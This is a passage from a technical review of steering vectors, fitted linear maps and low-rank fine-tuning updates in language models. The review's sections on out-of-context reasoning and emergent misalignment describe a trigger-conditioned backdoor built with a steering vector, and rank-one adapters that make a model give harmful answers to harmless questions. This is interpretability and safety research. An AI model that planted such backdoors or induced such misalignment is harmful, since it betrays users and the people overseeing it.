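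The study covered 20 concepts in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. For each concept, the researchers computed the difference between hidden states with and without the concept for 500 combinations of prompt and question. They used the average difference as the steering vector and searched over layers and strengths, with 50 trials per search. On average, the search came within 5% of its best score after 13.7 trials.

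They then ranked the layers by how well the individual difference vectors agreed at the end of the prompt, measured by their average cosine, and searched only the top 15. This cut the average number of trials to 8.2 and hardly changed the best score. It noticeably lowered the score for 8 of the 60 model-concept pairs, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case.

Some concepts remained difficult, and the researchers explain this with a ratio they call granularity:

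granularity = average cosine within a question / average cosine over all pairs

If the vectors agree equally well within and across questions, the ratio is 1, and one vector summarises them well. If the average cosine is 0.8 within a question but only 0.2 overall, the ratio is 4, and the concept's direction varies between questions. Granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best score found, and better averaging helped mostly when granularity was low. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* also gives evidence that some concepts limit what any single vector can do.

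The search results show that weak steering at a default layer is poor evidence that a concept needs several dimensions. However, the target in each search was the best single vector found, so a subspace of several directions might have scored higher.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, attribute more of the problem to geometry. They still assume that each concept has a fixed direction but allow the directions to overlap, which is unavoidable when there are more concepts than dimensions. For each input, the vector from the current state to one that expresses the target concept forms the axis of a cylinder. A general steering vector also has a component perpendicular to this axis, which can help or hinder steering depending on its direction.

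They argue that one cannot predict which it will do, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The difference (0.6, 0.8) could then be one unit of the third concept, or 0.6 units of the first plus 0.8 units of the second.

Gao and colleagues' experiments fit this account but do not test it very sharply. In Gemma-2B-IT, inputs with similar axes did not tend to need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034), but noisy measurements of the required strength could give the same result. When they shrank the perpendicular part, the concept appeared later and the text stayed coherent for longer. But this also shrinks the whole edit, which could explain both effects. They steered at only two preset layers per model, so better layers might have reduced some of the failures, though probably not all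 the differences between inputs.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, replace the vector with a soft projection called a conceptor. They pool states from both ends of a concept, such as positive and negative sentences, and average the outer products xxᵀ to get a matrix R. The conceptor is

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

A conceptor multiplies the component along a principal direction of size σ by σ/(σ + a⁻²). With a = 10, it keeps 90% of the component along a direction of size 0.09 and half of the component along one of size 0.01. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, conceptors raised the sentiment score on 68% of 500 held-out prompts, compared with 56% for vectors. Their advantage over vectors was smaller for political leaning (53% against 50%) and depressive language (54% against 50%). In the layer-by-layer comparison, conceptors helped most where the states spread over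 many dimensions and did about as well as vectors where one dimension dominated.

The comparison was not quite fair to single directions, although one would expect that pattern if dimension mattered. The usual steering vector points from negative to positive sentences. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues instead averaged both kinds together and subtracted the average of random sentences, so their vector points towards sentiment in general. They also tuned two settings for conceptors and only one for vectors.

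A conceptor also does not measure a concept's dimension. In the two Gemma models, the effective number of directions was between 196 and 199 for every concept, close to the maximum of 200, which is the number of training sentences. Like amplification, a conceptor cannot add a missing component, so it cannot do everything a steering vector can. The paper argues that it can, because the pooled subspace contains most of the usual steering vector.

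Both the cylindrical account and the granularity results imply that the best direction can change from one input to the next, but they differ on how many failures a better search would fix. To settle that, someone would have to tune a standard steering vector and a subspace on the same concepts, with the same layers and number of trials.

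## Whether a learned linear map reduces to a simpler edit

Researchers can fit an edit without choosing its form in advance. They fit a matrix that maps one set of hidden states to another, such as the states of sentences before and after negation, and then ask what kind of edit it is. The matrix may have millions of entries, but a shift or a rank-one update might work just as well.

### A procedure for identifying the map

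Let x and y be paired hidden states with averages x̄ and ȳ. Fit y ≈ Ax + b by least squares, and keep some pairs back for testing. Least squares sets b = ȳ − Ax̄, so

Ax + b = x + (ȳ − x̄) + (A − I)(x − x̄)

The learned map keeps the original state, shifts it by the difference in averages, and adds a change that depends on the state's deviation from the average. One can test these parts in order.

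1. Separate the shift. Predict the held-out pairs with x + (ȳ − x̄) alone. If this does as well as the full map, the map is a shift.
2. Subtract the identity. Take the SVD of A − I and also of A. If A − I has only a few sizeable pieces, the map is a low-rank update. If A has only a few, the map keeps only a few dimensions of the state.
3. Test for a projection. Check whether A² is close to A. If so, the projection is orthogonal when A is symmetric and oblique otherwise.
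4. Test for a rotation. AᵀA equals I for a rotation or a reflection. For any other matrix, the polar decomposition A = QS gives a stretch S followed by a rotation (or reflection) Q.
5. Truncate. Keep the r largest pieces of A or A − I, run the model on held-out inputs, and measure its behaviour for each r.

Leaving out the constant term b can make a shift look like a rank-one update. Suppose y = x + (0, 3), and the states x have mean (2, 0), variance 1 in each coordinate and no correlation. Fitting without b gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1.2, 1), which is the identity plus a rank-one update that adds 1.2 times the first coordinate to the second.

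Subtracting the identity only makes sense if x and y use the same coordinates. That is plausible for two layers of one residual stream, but not for two different models.

### Why the spectrum is not enough

Truncating a learned map can remove its whole effect on the states, even when the truncated matrix keeps most of the original's squared Frobenius norm. The matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 10 and 1, so its first rank-one piece holds 100/101, or 99%, of the squared norm. If every state lies along the second axis, as (0, 3) does, the full map returns (0, 3) and the map truncated to the first piece returns zero.

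*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) notes that the usual justification for truncating is the Eckart–Young theorem, which guarantees the smallest summed squared error for a given rank. That error weights every input direction equally, but hidden states vary more along some directions than others. Taking the SVD of AΣ^(1/2) instead of A, where Σ is the covariance of the centred states, accounts for this. With variances of 0.0001 and 1 along the two axes, the singular values become 0.1 and 1, and the second axis now accounts for 99% of the sum of their squares.

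Even this weighting measures only the size of the output, and later layers may ignore a large change and respond to a small one. The functional rank is therefore defined by behaviour. If m(r) is the score with r pieces and m is the score of the full map, it is the smallest r for which

m(r) ≥ m − ε

where ε is the loss one is willing to accept. In the example the functional rank is 2, although the second piece alone would be enough. As in a rank sweep, the result is only an upper bound.

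*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) measured functional rank in a small network with 256 hidden dimensions, trained on modular addition. Three of its weight matrices needed 12 pieces each for 100% accuracy, and the fourth needed 32. With only the remaining pieces, accuracy fell to chance. The necessary pieces held between 85.4% and 95.5% of the sum of the singular values, so a rule that keeps 95% of the sum would have overestimated the rank of three of the four matrices. Such a rule can also underestimate rank, because small pieces can be essential, as *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) found for weight changes during training.

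The rank a matrix appears to need can depend heavily on how much accuracy loss is acceptable. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) truncated a matrix of linear probes and found 85% accuracy at rank 80 and 99% at rank 120.

*When the Gradient Sees Rank* (2026) discusses an earlier study that added a matrix-valued state to GPT-2 and found that truncating it made no difference. The test task had a rank-one solution, so the result could not show whether training would produce a higher-rank state when a task requires one.

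### How fitting can create low rank

A ridge penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared entries of A to the loss, which pulls A towards zero. Along a principal direction in which the data have total squared size s², it multiplies the fit by s²/(s² + λ). Suppose the true map is the identity, the data have two principal directions with s² equal to 100 and 1, and λ = 10. The fitted matrix then has singular values of 0.91 and 0.09, and the larger accounts for 99% of the sum of their squares, so the fit looks like a projection onto one direction even though the true map changes nothing.

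Small samples can also limit the rank of the fitted map. With n input-output pairs and no constant term, the minimum-norm least-squares solution has rank at most n. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) wanted to fit the effect of a single vector θ. If every input is θ, the ridge solution is a multiple of ȳθᵀ, where ȳ is the mean output, so it has rank one regardless of what the network does. They therefore added random noise, half as long as θ, to each copy of θ. Their error guarantee requires at least a constant times d log(2d/δ) noisy copies, where d is the dimension of θ and δ sets the chance of failure. For d = 4,096 and δ = 0.05, that is about 49,000 times the constant, which is unspecified.

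A penalty can also pull the map towards the identity. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, train maps that only scale and shift each coordinate separately. Their optional penalty pulls each scale towards 1 and each shift towards 0, so a strong penalty leaves most coordinates unedited. This penalty makes A − I look simple, whereas a ridge penalty makes A look simple. Anyone who reports a low rank should therefore check whether it changes with the penalty and the number of pairs.

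A fitted map can predict well even when its rank is uninformative. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fitted Ax + b to 140 pairs, where x is a concept's steering vector and the target is the resulting change at layer 41. On held-out concepts, the predictions had an average cosine of 0.85 with the true changes, compared with 0.44 for scaling the steering vector and 0.31 for predicting the same change every time. Scaling is not enough, but 140 pairs cannot determine A in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the comparison omits a shift, x + b. The paper credits the improvement partly to rotation, although a general matrix can also stretch.

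### Why the smallest steering map is a shift

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proves that the smallest affine edit that makes one class's average equal another's is always a shift. The edit applies a map Wh + b to the states of a source class, such as toxic text, so that their average equals that of a target class, such as non-toxic text. It leaves target states alone. Of all such maps, the shift moves the source states least in average squared distance.

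Let μ and μ′ be the source and target averages, and let Σ be the source covariance. Matching the averages requires Wμ + b = μ′, so each source state h moves by

(μ′ − μ) + (W − I)(h − μ)

Since h − μ averages zero, the average squared distance is

‖μ′ − μ‖² + trace[(W − I)Σ(W − I)ᵀ]

W affects only the trace, which is never negative and equals zero exactly when (W − I)Σ = 0. Setting W = I satisfies this condition and gives b = μ′ − μ, so the best map simply adds the difference in averages, as many steering methods already do. LEACE produces a projection instead because it has to apply the same map to both classes.

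If the source states vary in every direction, W = I is the only solution. Otherwise the solutions are

W = I + X(I − P)

where P projects orthogonally onto the directions in which the source states vary, and X is any matrix. (Singh and colleagues print the last two factors in the opposite order, which generally breaks the condition.) They describe the extra term as low-rank, but that depends on the sample. A hundred states vary in at most 99 directions, so at d = 4,096 the extra term can have rank 3,997. A learned W can look nothing like the identity and still be a pure shift on every state used to fit it. It is therefore safer to compare two maps by what they do to real states than by their entries.

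*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) derives the same shift in another way. If both classes are Gaussian with identity covariance, the direction that most quickly makes the target class more likely relative to the source is μ′ − μ at every point.

The theorem gives the smallest edit that meets a goal, which can differ from how a network relates two sets of states. If a layer doubles every state, the smallest edit that matches the averages is still a shift, even though each individual state is paired with its double.

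### Matching the covariances as well

After a shift, the two classes have the same average but may still differ in spread. Singh and colleagues therefore add the requirement WΣWᵀ = Σ′, where Σ′ is the target covariance. If both covariances have full rank, the smallest map is

W = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ^(1/2) Σ′ Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2), with b = μ′ − Wμ

This W is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so it stretches along perpendicular axes and its rotation part is the identity. The map reduces to a shift only when Σ = Σ′. For example, let the source have average (1, 0) and variances 1 and 4, and the target average (3, 0) and variances 4 and 4, with no correlations. Then W doubles the first coordinate and b = (1, 0). The map sends the state (2, 0) to (5, 0), whereas shifting by the difference between the averages would send it to (4, 0).

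Singh and colleagues compared the two edits on biographies, using a classifier that predicts a person's profession. They measured how much its rate of correct predictions differed between men and women, as a root mean square over 28 professions:

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.143 |
| Shift | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.139 |
| Shift and matched covariances | 0.093 | 0.070 | 0.085 |

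Matching the covariances lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. In text written by GPT-2 large, the share of toxic completions fell from 25% to 16% with a shift and to 9% with matched covariances, but perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the shift and to 30.7 with matched covariances. In an experiment on dialect bias, the two edits did about equally well. A shift is therefore sometimes enough, but being optimal under the first requirement does not guarantee that it will be enough.

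Both edits also require the class of each state. For the biographies, a small neural network predicted the class with 96.8% accuracy. Choosing a branch by class makes the whole edit nonlinear, even though each branch is affine.

### From a subject to an answer

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it. For "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the hidden state at "Davis" in an earlier layer and o the final state from which the model predicts "trumpet". They approximate the computation between the two as

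o ≈ βWs + b

W is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of o with respect to s, averaged over eight examples. Each example gives a full d × d matrix, so W can have a rank far above eight, unlike a regression on eight examples, which matched the model less often.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tests 47 relations in GPT-J by approximating the object representation o as βWs + b, where s is the subject representation and W is the Jacobian of o with respect to s. It measures faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the approximation predicts the same next token as the model. Average faithfulness was 17% with b alone, 43% with W as calculated, and 59% with β = 2.25, which corrects for the Jacobian's tendency to underestimate changes in o. Decoding s directly or after adding a constant did worse, so these relations do not generally reduce to the identity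 or a shift. Some do not reduce to a linear map either. For company CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J could correctly name dozens of them.

Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the map to change the model's answer to that of another subject, with state s′ and final state o′:

s → s + W†(o′ − o)

W† inverts only the r largest singular components of W. The success rate rose until r reached 256 and then fell, while faithfulness stayed level. Inverting a component means dividing by its singular value, so components with small singular values magnify errors. Suppose W has singular values of 10 and 0.01 along the two axes, and the intended change of (10, 0) comes with an error of 0.05 in the second coordinate. The full inverse gives (1, 5), which is mostly error, and the rank-one inverse gives (1, 0). The best rank balances lost information against amplified noise, so 256 is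 not an estimate of how many dimensions a relation has.

If the linear approximation were exact, this edit would reduce to a familiar one. In that case o′ − o = βW(s′ − s), and W†W = VVᵀ, where the columns of V are the r input directions that survive truncation. The edit becomes

s → s + βVVᵀ(s′ − s)

This is an interchange along r directions that overshoots by a factor of β. It fits the finding that the edit succeeded and failed at much the same layers as inserting all of s′.

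The edits succeeded 81% of the time on average. For almost every relation, they succeeded more often than the map predicted the model's answer. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank for each relation to maximise edit success, which may explain part of the gap. The gap is still a good reason to test a map's predictions as well as its edits.

The maps are also less specific than their names suggest. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties, such as which country something belongs to, or whether it is a capital city or a food. This overlap helps explain why the researchers could compress collections of maps without losing much accuracy. A map can therefore pass every test on its own relation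 even if it computes something more general.

### Concept and token maps

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, built their maps from a model's weights, so neither a penalty nor a small sample could have lowered the rank. They used two groups of attention heads in Llama-2-7b: concept heads, which copy the meanings of earlier words, and token heads, which copy the exact tokens. For each group, they summed the matrices W_O W_V of the top 80 heads. Each matrix has rank at most 128, but a sum of 80 can reach the full rank of 4,096, and both sums did.

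The maps were tested on word analogies. For example, a map was applied to the hidden states of "Athens", "Greece" and "China" to check whether Athens − Greece + China landed nearest to Beijing. The concept map reached 80% accuracy, compared with 47% for the raw hidden states. The token map did better when the answer depended on spelling, as in "code" and "coding".

They then kept only the largest components of each map. Accuracy held up down to rank 256, or 6% of the full rank. They conclude that the maps in effect project hidden states onto a lower-dimensional subspace. This is right in the loose sense that 256 dimensions are enough, but applying a strict projection twice gives the same result as applying it once, and they did not test whether the maps do this. The analogies also depend only on distances between transformed states, so the result does not show that the model would still work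 if its own heads had the truncated weights.

### The rotation and stretch of task vectors

Yang, Cho and colleagues studied a learned task vector, θ, which they trained by gradient descent so that adding it to a hidden state makes the model perform a task without seeing examples. When added at the last token in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, such vectors averaged 83.5% accuracy over seven tasks, compared with about 38% for vectors extracted from the model's own states. The edit is a shift of the hidden state, and the fitted matrix A describes what the later layers do to that shift.

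One test of the learned linear map A used it to calculate which direction should raise the scores of the labels "positive" and "negative" in a sentiment task. This direction was scaled to the length of the trained vector θ and added in its place, and at most layers it worked about as well as θ. So A captures much of what makes the model answer with a label, though the test does not show that A predicts the rest of the final state.

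Yang, Cho and colleagues then split the linear map A into a stretch S and a rotation Q. Vectors trained for early layers decode to unrelated tokens, but after multiplication by Q they decode to words related to the task. The cosine between a trained vector θ and Qθ rises with the depth of the layer θ was trained for, so they conclude that subsequent layers rotate early vectors towards the labels and mainly stretch late ones.

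Every matrix has a polar decomposition, so only the trend with depth is a finding. A stretch can also turn a vector. For example, the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) has Q = I, but it turns (1, 1) by 39 degrees. So θ can change direction even if a late-layer Q is close to the identity. Q also gives A's smallest singular components as much weight as its largest, and a penalised fit estimates the small ones poorly. Comparing θ with Aθ directly would avoid both problems.

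### A shift against a single rotation

A rotation can fit one dataset very well and still be the wrong description. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) predicts how a sentence's embedding (a vector for the whole sentence) changes when the sentence becomes negative, conditional or more polite. The methods it compares include one global rotation and an average difference adapted to embeddings of constant length.

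On pairs of English sentences that differ in grammar, the rotation's predictions had a cosine of 0.99 with the true embeddings, and the average difference's predictions had a cosine of 0.97. When both were fitted on one language and tested on another, the rotation scored only 0.25 to 0.62, while the average difference scored 0.72 to 0.91. One likely reason is that a rotation in 1,024 dimensions has about 524,000 free parameters, so it can fit details of the training language that do not carry over to other languages. Comparing the two methods does not show whether either is better than leaving the embedding unchanged, which might already score well because a sentence and its negation share most of their words.

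### Which maps reduced, and to what

| Map | Simplest form that was adequate | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest map that matches class averages | Shift | Proof |
| Smallest map that also matches covariances | Shift and a stretch along perpendicular axes | Proof |
| Subject to answer, for about half of 47 relations | Affine map, but not the identity or a shift | Same next token as the model |
| Concept and token maps | Map of rank 256 instead of 4,096 | Accuracy on word analogies |
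| Later layers' effect on a task vector | Linear map, with less rotation in later layers | Accuracy of a substitute vector, and the angle between θ and Qθ |
| Changes to a sentence's grammar or tone | Shift adapted to constant length | Transfer between languages |

None of the maps measured in trained language models was a rank-one edit. But researchers varied the rank only for the relation maps and the concept and token maps, so the others could still have a low functional rank.

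## Whether a fine-tuning update reduces to a rank-one edit

A fine-tuning update to a layer is a learned matrix ΔW, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. It changes the layer's output for an input x by ΔWx. The update could reduce to something simpler because ΔW has low rank, or because ΔWx is nearly the same vector for every input the layer receives.

### A rank-one LoRA as a steering vector of varying strength

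In a LoRA update BA of rank one, B is a single vector b and A is a single row aᵀ, so

ΔWx = b(a·x)

The adapter adds a steering vector b with strength a·x. Suppose the layer receives the inputs (10, 1), (10.2, −3) and (9.9, 2). If a = (1, 0), the adapter adds 10b, 10.2b and 9.9b, which is almost a constant shift. If a = (0, 1), it adds b, −3b and 2b, so the size and sign of the shift depend on the input. Hidden states in language models often have very large, nearly constant values along a few directions, and an adapter whose a points along one of them adds an almost constant shift.

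For an update of any rank, one can separate the constant part from the rest. If x̄ is the average input, then

ΔWx = ΔWx̄ + ΔW(x − x̄)

The first term is a steering vector, and only the second depends on the input. The second term can be large even when ΔW has low rank. If the inputs are (10, 1) and (10, −1) equally often, a rank-one update that depends only on the second coordinate has no constant part. If ΔW is instead the two-dimensional identity, which has rank two, the constant part is (10, 0) and accounts for 99% of the average squared change, so the update is nearly a shift.

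### Which matrix the update changes

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves that the effect of a rank-one update depends on which attention matrix it changes. The proof uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, so the weight aⱼ on token j is the dot product of the current token's query and token j's key. A head still adds the sum of aⱼ W_O W_V hⱼ over tokens j to the residual stream.

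Adding u kᵀ to the value matrix W_V changes the head's output by

W_O u · Σⱼ aⱼ(k·hⱼ)

The sum is a single number, so the change lies along W_O u for any data. For the same reason, adding u kᵀ to the output matrix W_O also gives a change that always lies along u.

Updates to the query or key matrix change the weights aⱼ instead, so the output changes by a weighted combination of the values in the context. If two tokens contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1), moving half a unit of weight from the first to the second changes the output by (−0.5, 0.5). If they contribute (1, 0) and (1, 1), the same move changes the output by (0, 0.5), which is 45 degrees from the previous direction. How much such an update resembles steering therefore depends on the inputs.

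The experiments matched the proof. Value and output updates produced exactly rank-one shifts. Query and key updates produced less concentrated shifts and needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When training could change all the attention matrices, the query and key changes also contributed, and their effects did not simply add to those of the value and output changes.

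The result for output matrices also holds for ordinary softmax attention, because the argument doesn't depend on where the weights aⱼ come from. But for value matrices in a model with several heads, u has one segment per head, and each head scales its segment by its own attention weights, so a rank-one change to the full value matrix can produce shifts in as many directions as there are heads. Later layers can also turn shifts along a line into more complicated ones.

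### Matching weight changes to hidden-state changes

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare small changes to weights and to hidden states in a gated MLP, the kind most current language models use:

MLP(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h

Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If the hidden state changes by Δh, then W_g h changes by W_gΔh and W_u h changes by W_uΔh. If the weights change instead, these products change by ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h, and the output also gains the term ΔW_d m. To first order, the two kinds of change otherwise have the same form.

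For any one state, there is usually some Δh before the MLP that reproduces the whole first-order effect of a weight change. But the required Δh varies with the state, so this equivalence doesn't give a fixed steering vector.

Adila and colleagues recommend editing the state after the whole block. An edit there can supply the extra term directly and also covers changes from attention. Covering attention matters because the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the block's output in the Llama model they measured. Their small edits came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning on average, while training 0.04% as many parameters. However, the edits were functions of the hidden state, so the result does not show that constant shifts are enough.

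They also show that neither kind of change can fully replace the other. For example, a one-dimensional block that maps x to x + ReLU(x) sends 1 to 2 and −1 to −1, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Fine-tuning the MLP's output weight rescales only the ReLU term, which is zero at −1, so it can change the first result but not the second. Multiplying the block's output by a constant changes both results in the same proportion. Sending 1 to 3 and −1 to −2 requires both halving the ReLU term and doubling the block's output.

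Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn an existing LoRA update into a steering vector. They multiply the update by a strength s and approximate the resulting hidden state as

h(x, s) ≈ h(x) + s·g(x)

where g(x) is the derivative at s = 0. The steering vector is the average of g(x) over a sample of states.

The approximation introduces two errors. The first comes from ignoring curvature in s. If adapters in two successive layers each multiply a number by 1 + s, the exact product is 1 + 2s + s², while the approximation gives 1 + 2s. These are 1.21 and 1.2 at s = 0.1, but 4 and 3 at full strength (s = 1). The second error comes from averaging g(x), which discards how it differs between inputs. Kunda and colleagues bound both errors using the hidden state's second derivatives.

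They report that their vectors control behaviour more accurately than existing steering methods, both for single behaviours and for combinations. They also got better vectors by merging adapters with a penalty on curvature, so curvature probably causes errors in ordinary adapters.

### Adapters that add almost parallel vectors

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found adapters that come close to being steering vectors. Out-of-context reasoning means using facts from fine-tuning to answer questions of a different kind. For example, a model trains on distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and can then say which real city "City 12345" is. In other tasks, the model was trained to choose risky or safe options and then asked to describe its attitude to risk, or trained to predict the outputs of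 an unnamed function and then asked to describe the function.

They trained rank-64 adapters on the MLP output matrix of a single layer in Gemma 3 12B. For each task, they collected the vectors that the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The cosines between these 40 vectors almost always had an absolute value close to one. So although the adapter could write in 64 directions, it wrote essentially along one line, even on unrelated text. This doesn't show that the adapter added the same vector at every token, because absolute cosines ignore sign and length.

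A stronger test replaces the adapter with a fixed vector. Wang and colleagues extracted one from the adapter by averaging or by taking the main direction of variation. On the function task, the extracted vector matched the adapter in early layers, but its results varied more and generalised less well overall. Vectors they trained directly matched or outperformed the adapters on the tasks other than the backdoor task described below.

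The vectors for cities and functions were partly conditional, because the code added them only at the codename's tokens. The finding also comes from adapters trained on a single layer, and it may not describe fine-tuning that changes every layer. Adapters trained on all layers performed about as well on the risk task but almost completely failed the out-of-context tests for cities and functions.

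Vectors from different training runs on the same function had low cosine similarity to one another. They also had low cosine similarity to the obvious candidate, the average state for the real function's name minus the average state for its codename. Many different vectors can therefore produce the behaviour.

A constant vector can produce conditional behaviour. In the backdoor task, the model should choose risky options only when a trigger appears in the prompt. A vector added at the last token was close to 100% accurate on new examples of the same kind. When Wang and colleagues restored the last token's original attention queries in all the layers they patched, the trigger stopped working. The vector seems to make the last token attend to the trigger when there is one, so the rest of the network makes the behaviour conditional. Neither vectors nor adapters passed the out-of-context version,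 in which the model had to report that it had a backdoor.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, also gives harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that a single rank-one adapter can be enough to cause it, using a setup from earlier work by Edward Turner and others. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Anna Soligo and others, which found that models with different fine-tuning converge on similar directions for misalignment.

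A direction shared between models need not match the direction along which any one adapter writes. Suppose an adapter adds b early in the network, which causes a later layer to add 10r, where r is orthogonal to b and has the same length. Misaligned states then differ from aligned ones by b + 10r, whose cosine with b is about 0.1. The adapter can therefore cause all of the misalignment even when the cosine between the two directions is low.

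*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests the effect with fixed vectors. It runs the base model and a narrowly fine-tuned one on the same prompts, averages the differences between their hidden states, and adds the average to the base model. This average keeps only the part of the change that is constant across prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found moderate-to-high overlap between the subspaces these differences occupy on training prompts and on broad evaluation prompts. The overlap helps explain why narrow training has broad effects, but it is weaker than the near-parallel alignment of the vectors in Wang and colleagues' adapters.

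Rao and colleagues then tested how robust emergent misalignment is by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on bad and good financial advice. They used either one rank-one adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. At intervals, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and another language model scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

At first, about 40 good examples seemed to realign the model almost at once, and further bad examples no longer misaligned it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, training on bad advice misaligned the realigned model again. The earlier result was therefore mostly an artefact of answer length and should not be treated as evidence about a stable direction inside the model.

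They also tried to reproduce a reported internal sign of misalignment, a sudden turn in the path of the adapter's weights during training. With v(t) as the weights at step t, they computed the cosine between v(t + 5) − v(t) and v(t − 5) − v(t), which is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they reverse. The rank-one adapter's path had a sharp turn around step 200 in the first phase, but many peaks and troughs in later phases, and the turns did not track misalignment. This evidence is indirect, because the misalignment scores they compare against come from the rank-32 runs. The rank-one adapter did cause misalignment in their experiments, so they mostly challenge how lasting the effect is and whether adapter weights can predict it.

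### The largest piece of a reinforcement-learning update

LoRA fixes the maximum rank before training, so a low-rank LoRA update cannot show that the task favours low rank. Full fine-tuning is a better test because it doesn't impose this limit. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward answers more likely. They took the SVD of ΔW for each weight matrix, kept only the component with the largest singular value, rescaled it, and added it to the base model.

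The resulting models had on average 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. Cai and colleagues say this recovers over 99% of the gains, but their main comparison divides the edited model's accuracy by the fully trained model's, which doesn't measure the share of the gain recovered. For example, if training raises accuracy from 70% to 80% and the edited model scores 79.2%, it has 99% of the full model's accuracy but 92% of the gain. If the base model already scored 78%, the edited model would have only 60% of the gain.

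The largest piece improved reasoning the most on its own, but several others with large singular values also improved it considerably, so the results do not show that only one direction per matrix is useful. Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary distillation, which train on fixed answers, needed many more pieces to produce their gains.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, ran a similar test on on-policy distillation. In this method the student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. They kept the largest 1% of the pieces in each matrix of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and rescaled them. The scores are averages over 16 answers per problem on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students:

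| Training and test | Base model | Fully trained | Top 1% of pieces | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation, AIME 2024 | 29.17% | 39.38% | 41.46% | 120% |
| On-policy distillation, AIME 2025 | 24.38% | 27.08% | 27.50% | 115% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, AIME 2024 | 29.17% | 38.33% | 1.67% | −300% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, AIME 2025 | 24.38% | 28.96% | 1.46% | −500% |

The figures above 100% are not good evidence that truncation improves the model. Each score covers 480 answers, 16 for each of the 30 problems in that year's AIME. On the 2025 exam, the fully trained model got 13 more answers right than the base model and the truncated model got 15 more, so the 115% figure reflects a difference of two answers. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is far too large to be noise, but the rescaling may explain part of it.

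### How much the rescaling adds

Both studies multiply the pieces they keep until the edited matrix is as large as the full update, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a single piece, the factor is

√(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁

Suppose an update has one piece of size 3 and 91 pieces of size 1. Its total size is √(9 + 91) = 10, so the test scales the largest piece up from 3 to 10. This moves the model more than three times as far in that direction as training did.

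Yu and colleagues report how much of the squared size the largest piece holds in a typical matrix, from which one can calculate the factor. All three updates below start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Share in the largest piece | Factor for rescaling it |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 10.92% | 3.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.22% | 4.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.15% | 6.8 |

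None of these updates is close to rank one in the ordinary sense. At the tolerance Yu and colleagues used, the typical matrix had full rank in every case. The rescaled test can show that a large enough change along the leading direction is sufficient. It doesn't show that the small remaining components did nothing during training, because rescaling the leading component may make up for their absence.

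When Cai and colleagues varied the size of the rescaled piece, reasoning accuracy rose quickly and peaked at about 0.7 times the full update's size. With a rescaling factor of 4, plain truncation leaves a piece only 0.25 times that size, so it would probably recover noticeably less accuracy. It would also measure the update's functional rank more directly.

Rescaling also makes supervised fine-tuning look worse. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the supervised fine-tuning update was 17 times as large as the distillation update. Most matrices kept 16 pieces, and rescaling them to the full update's size multiplied them by about 2.6 for supervised fine-tuning and 1.9 for distillation. An edit that lowers accuracy from 29% to under 2% has broken the model, possibly by pushing too far along directions that would be useful at their original size. Only a test without rescaling could show whether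 that happened.

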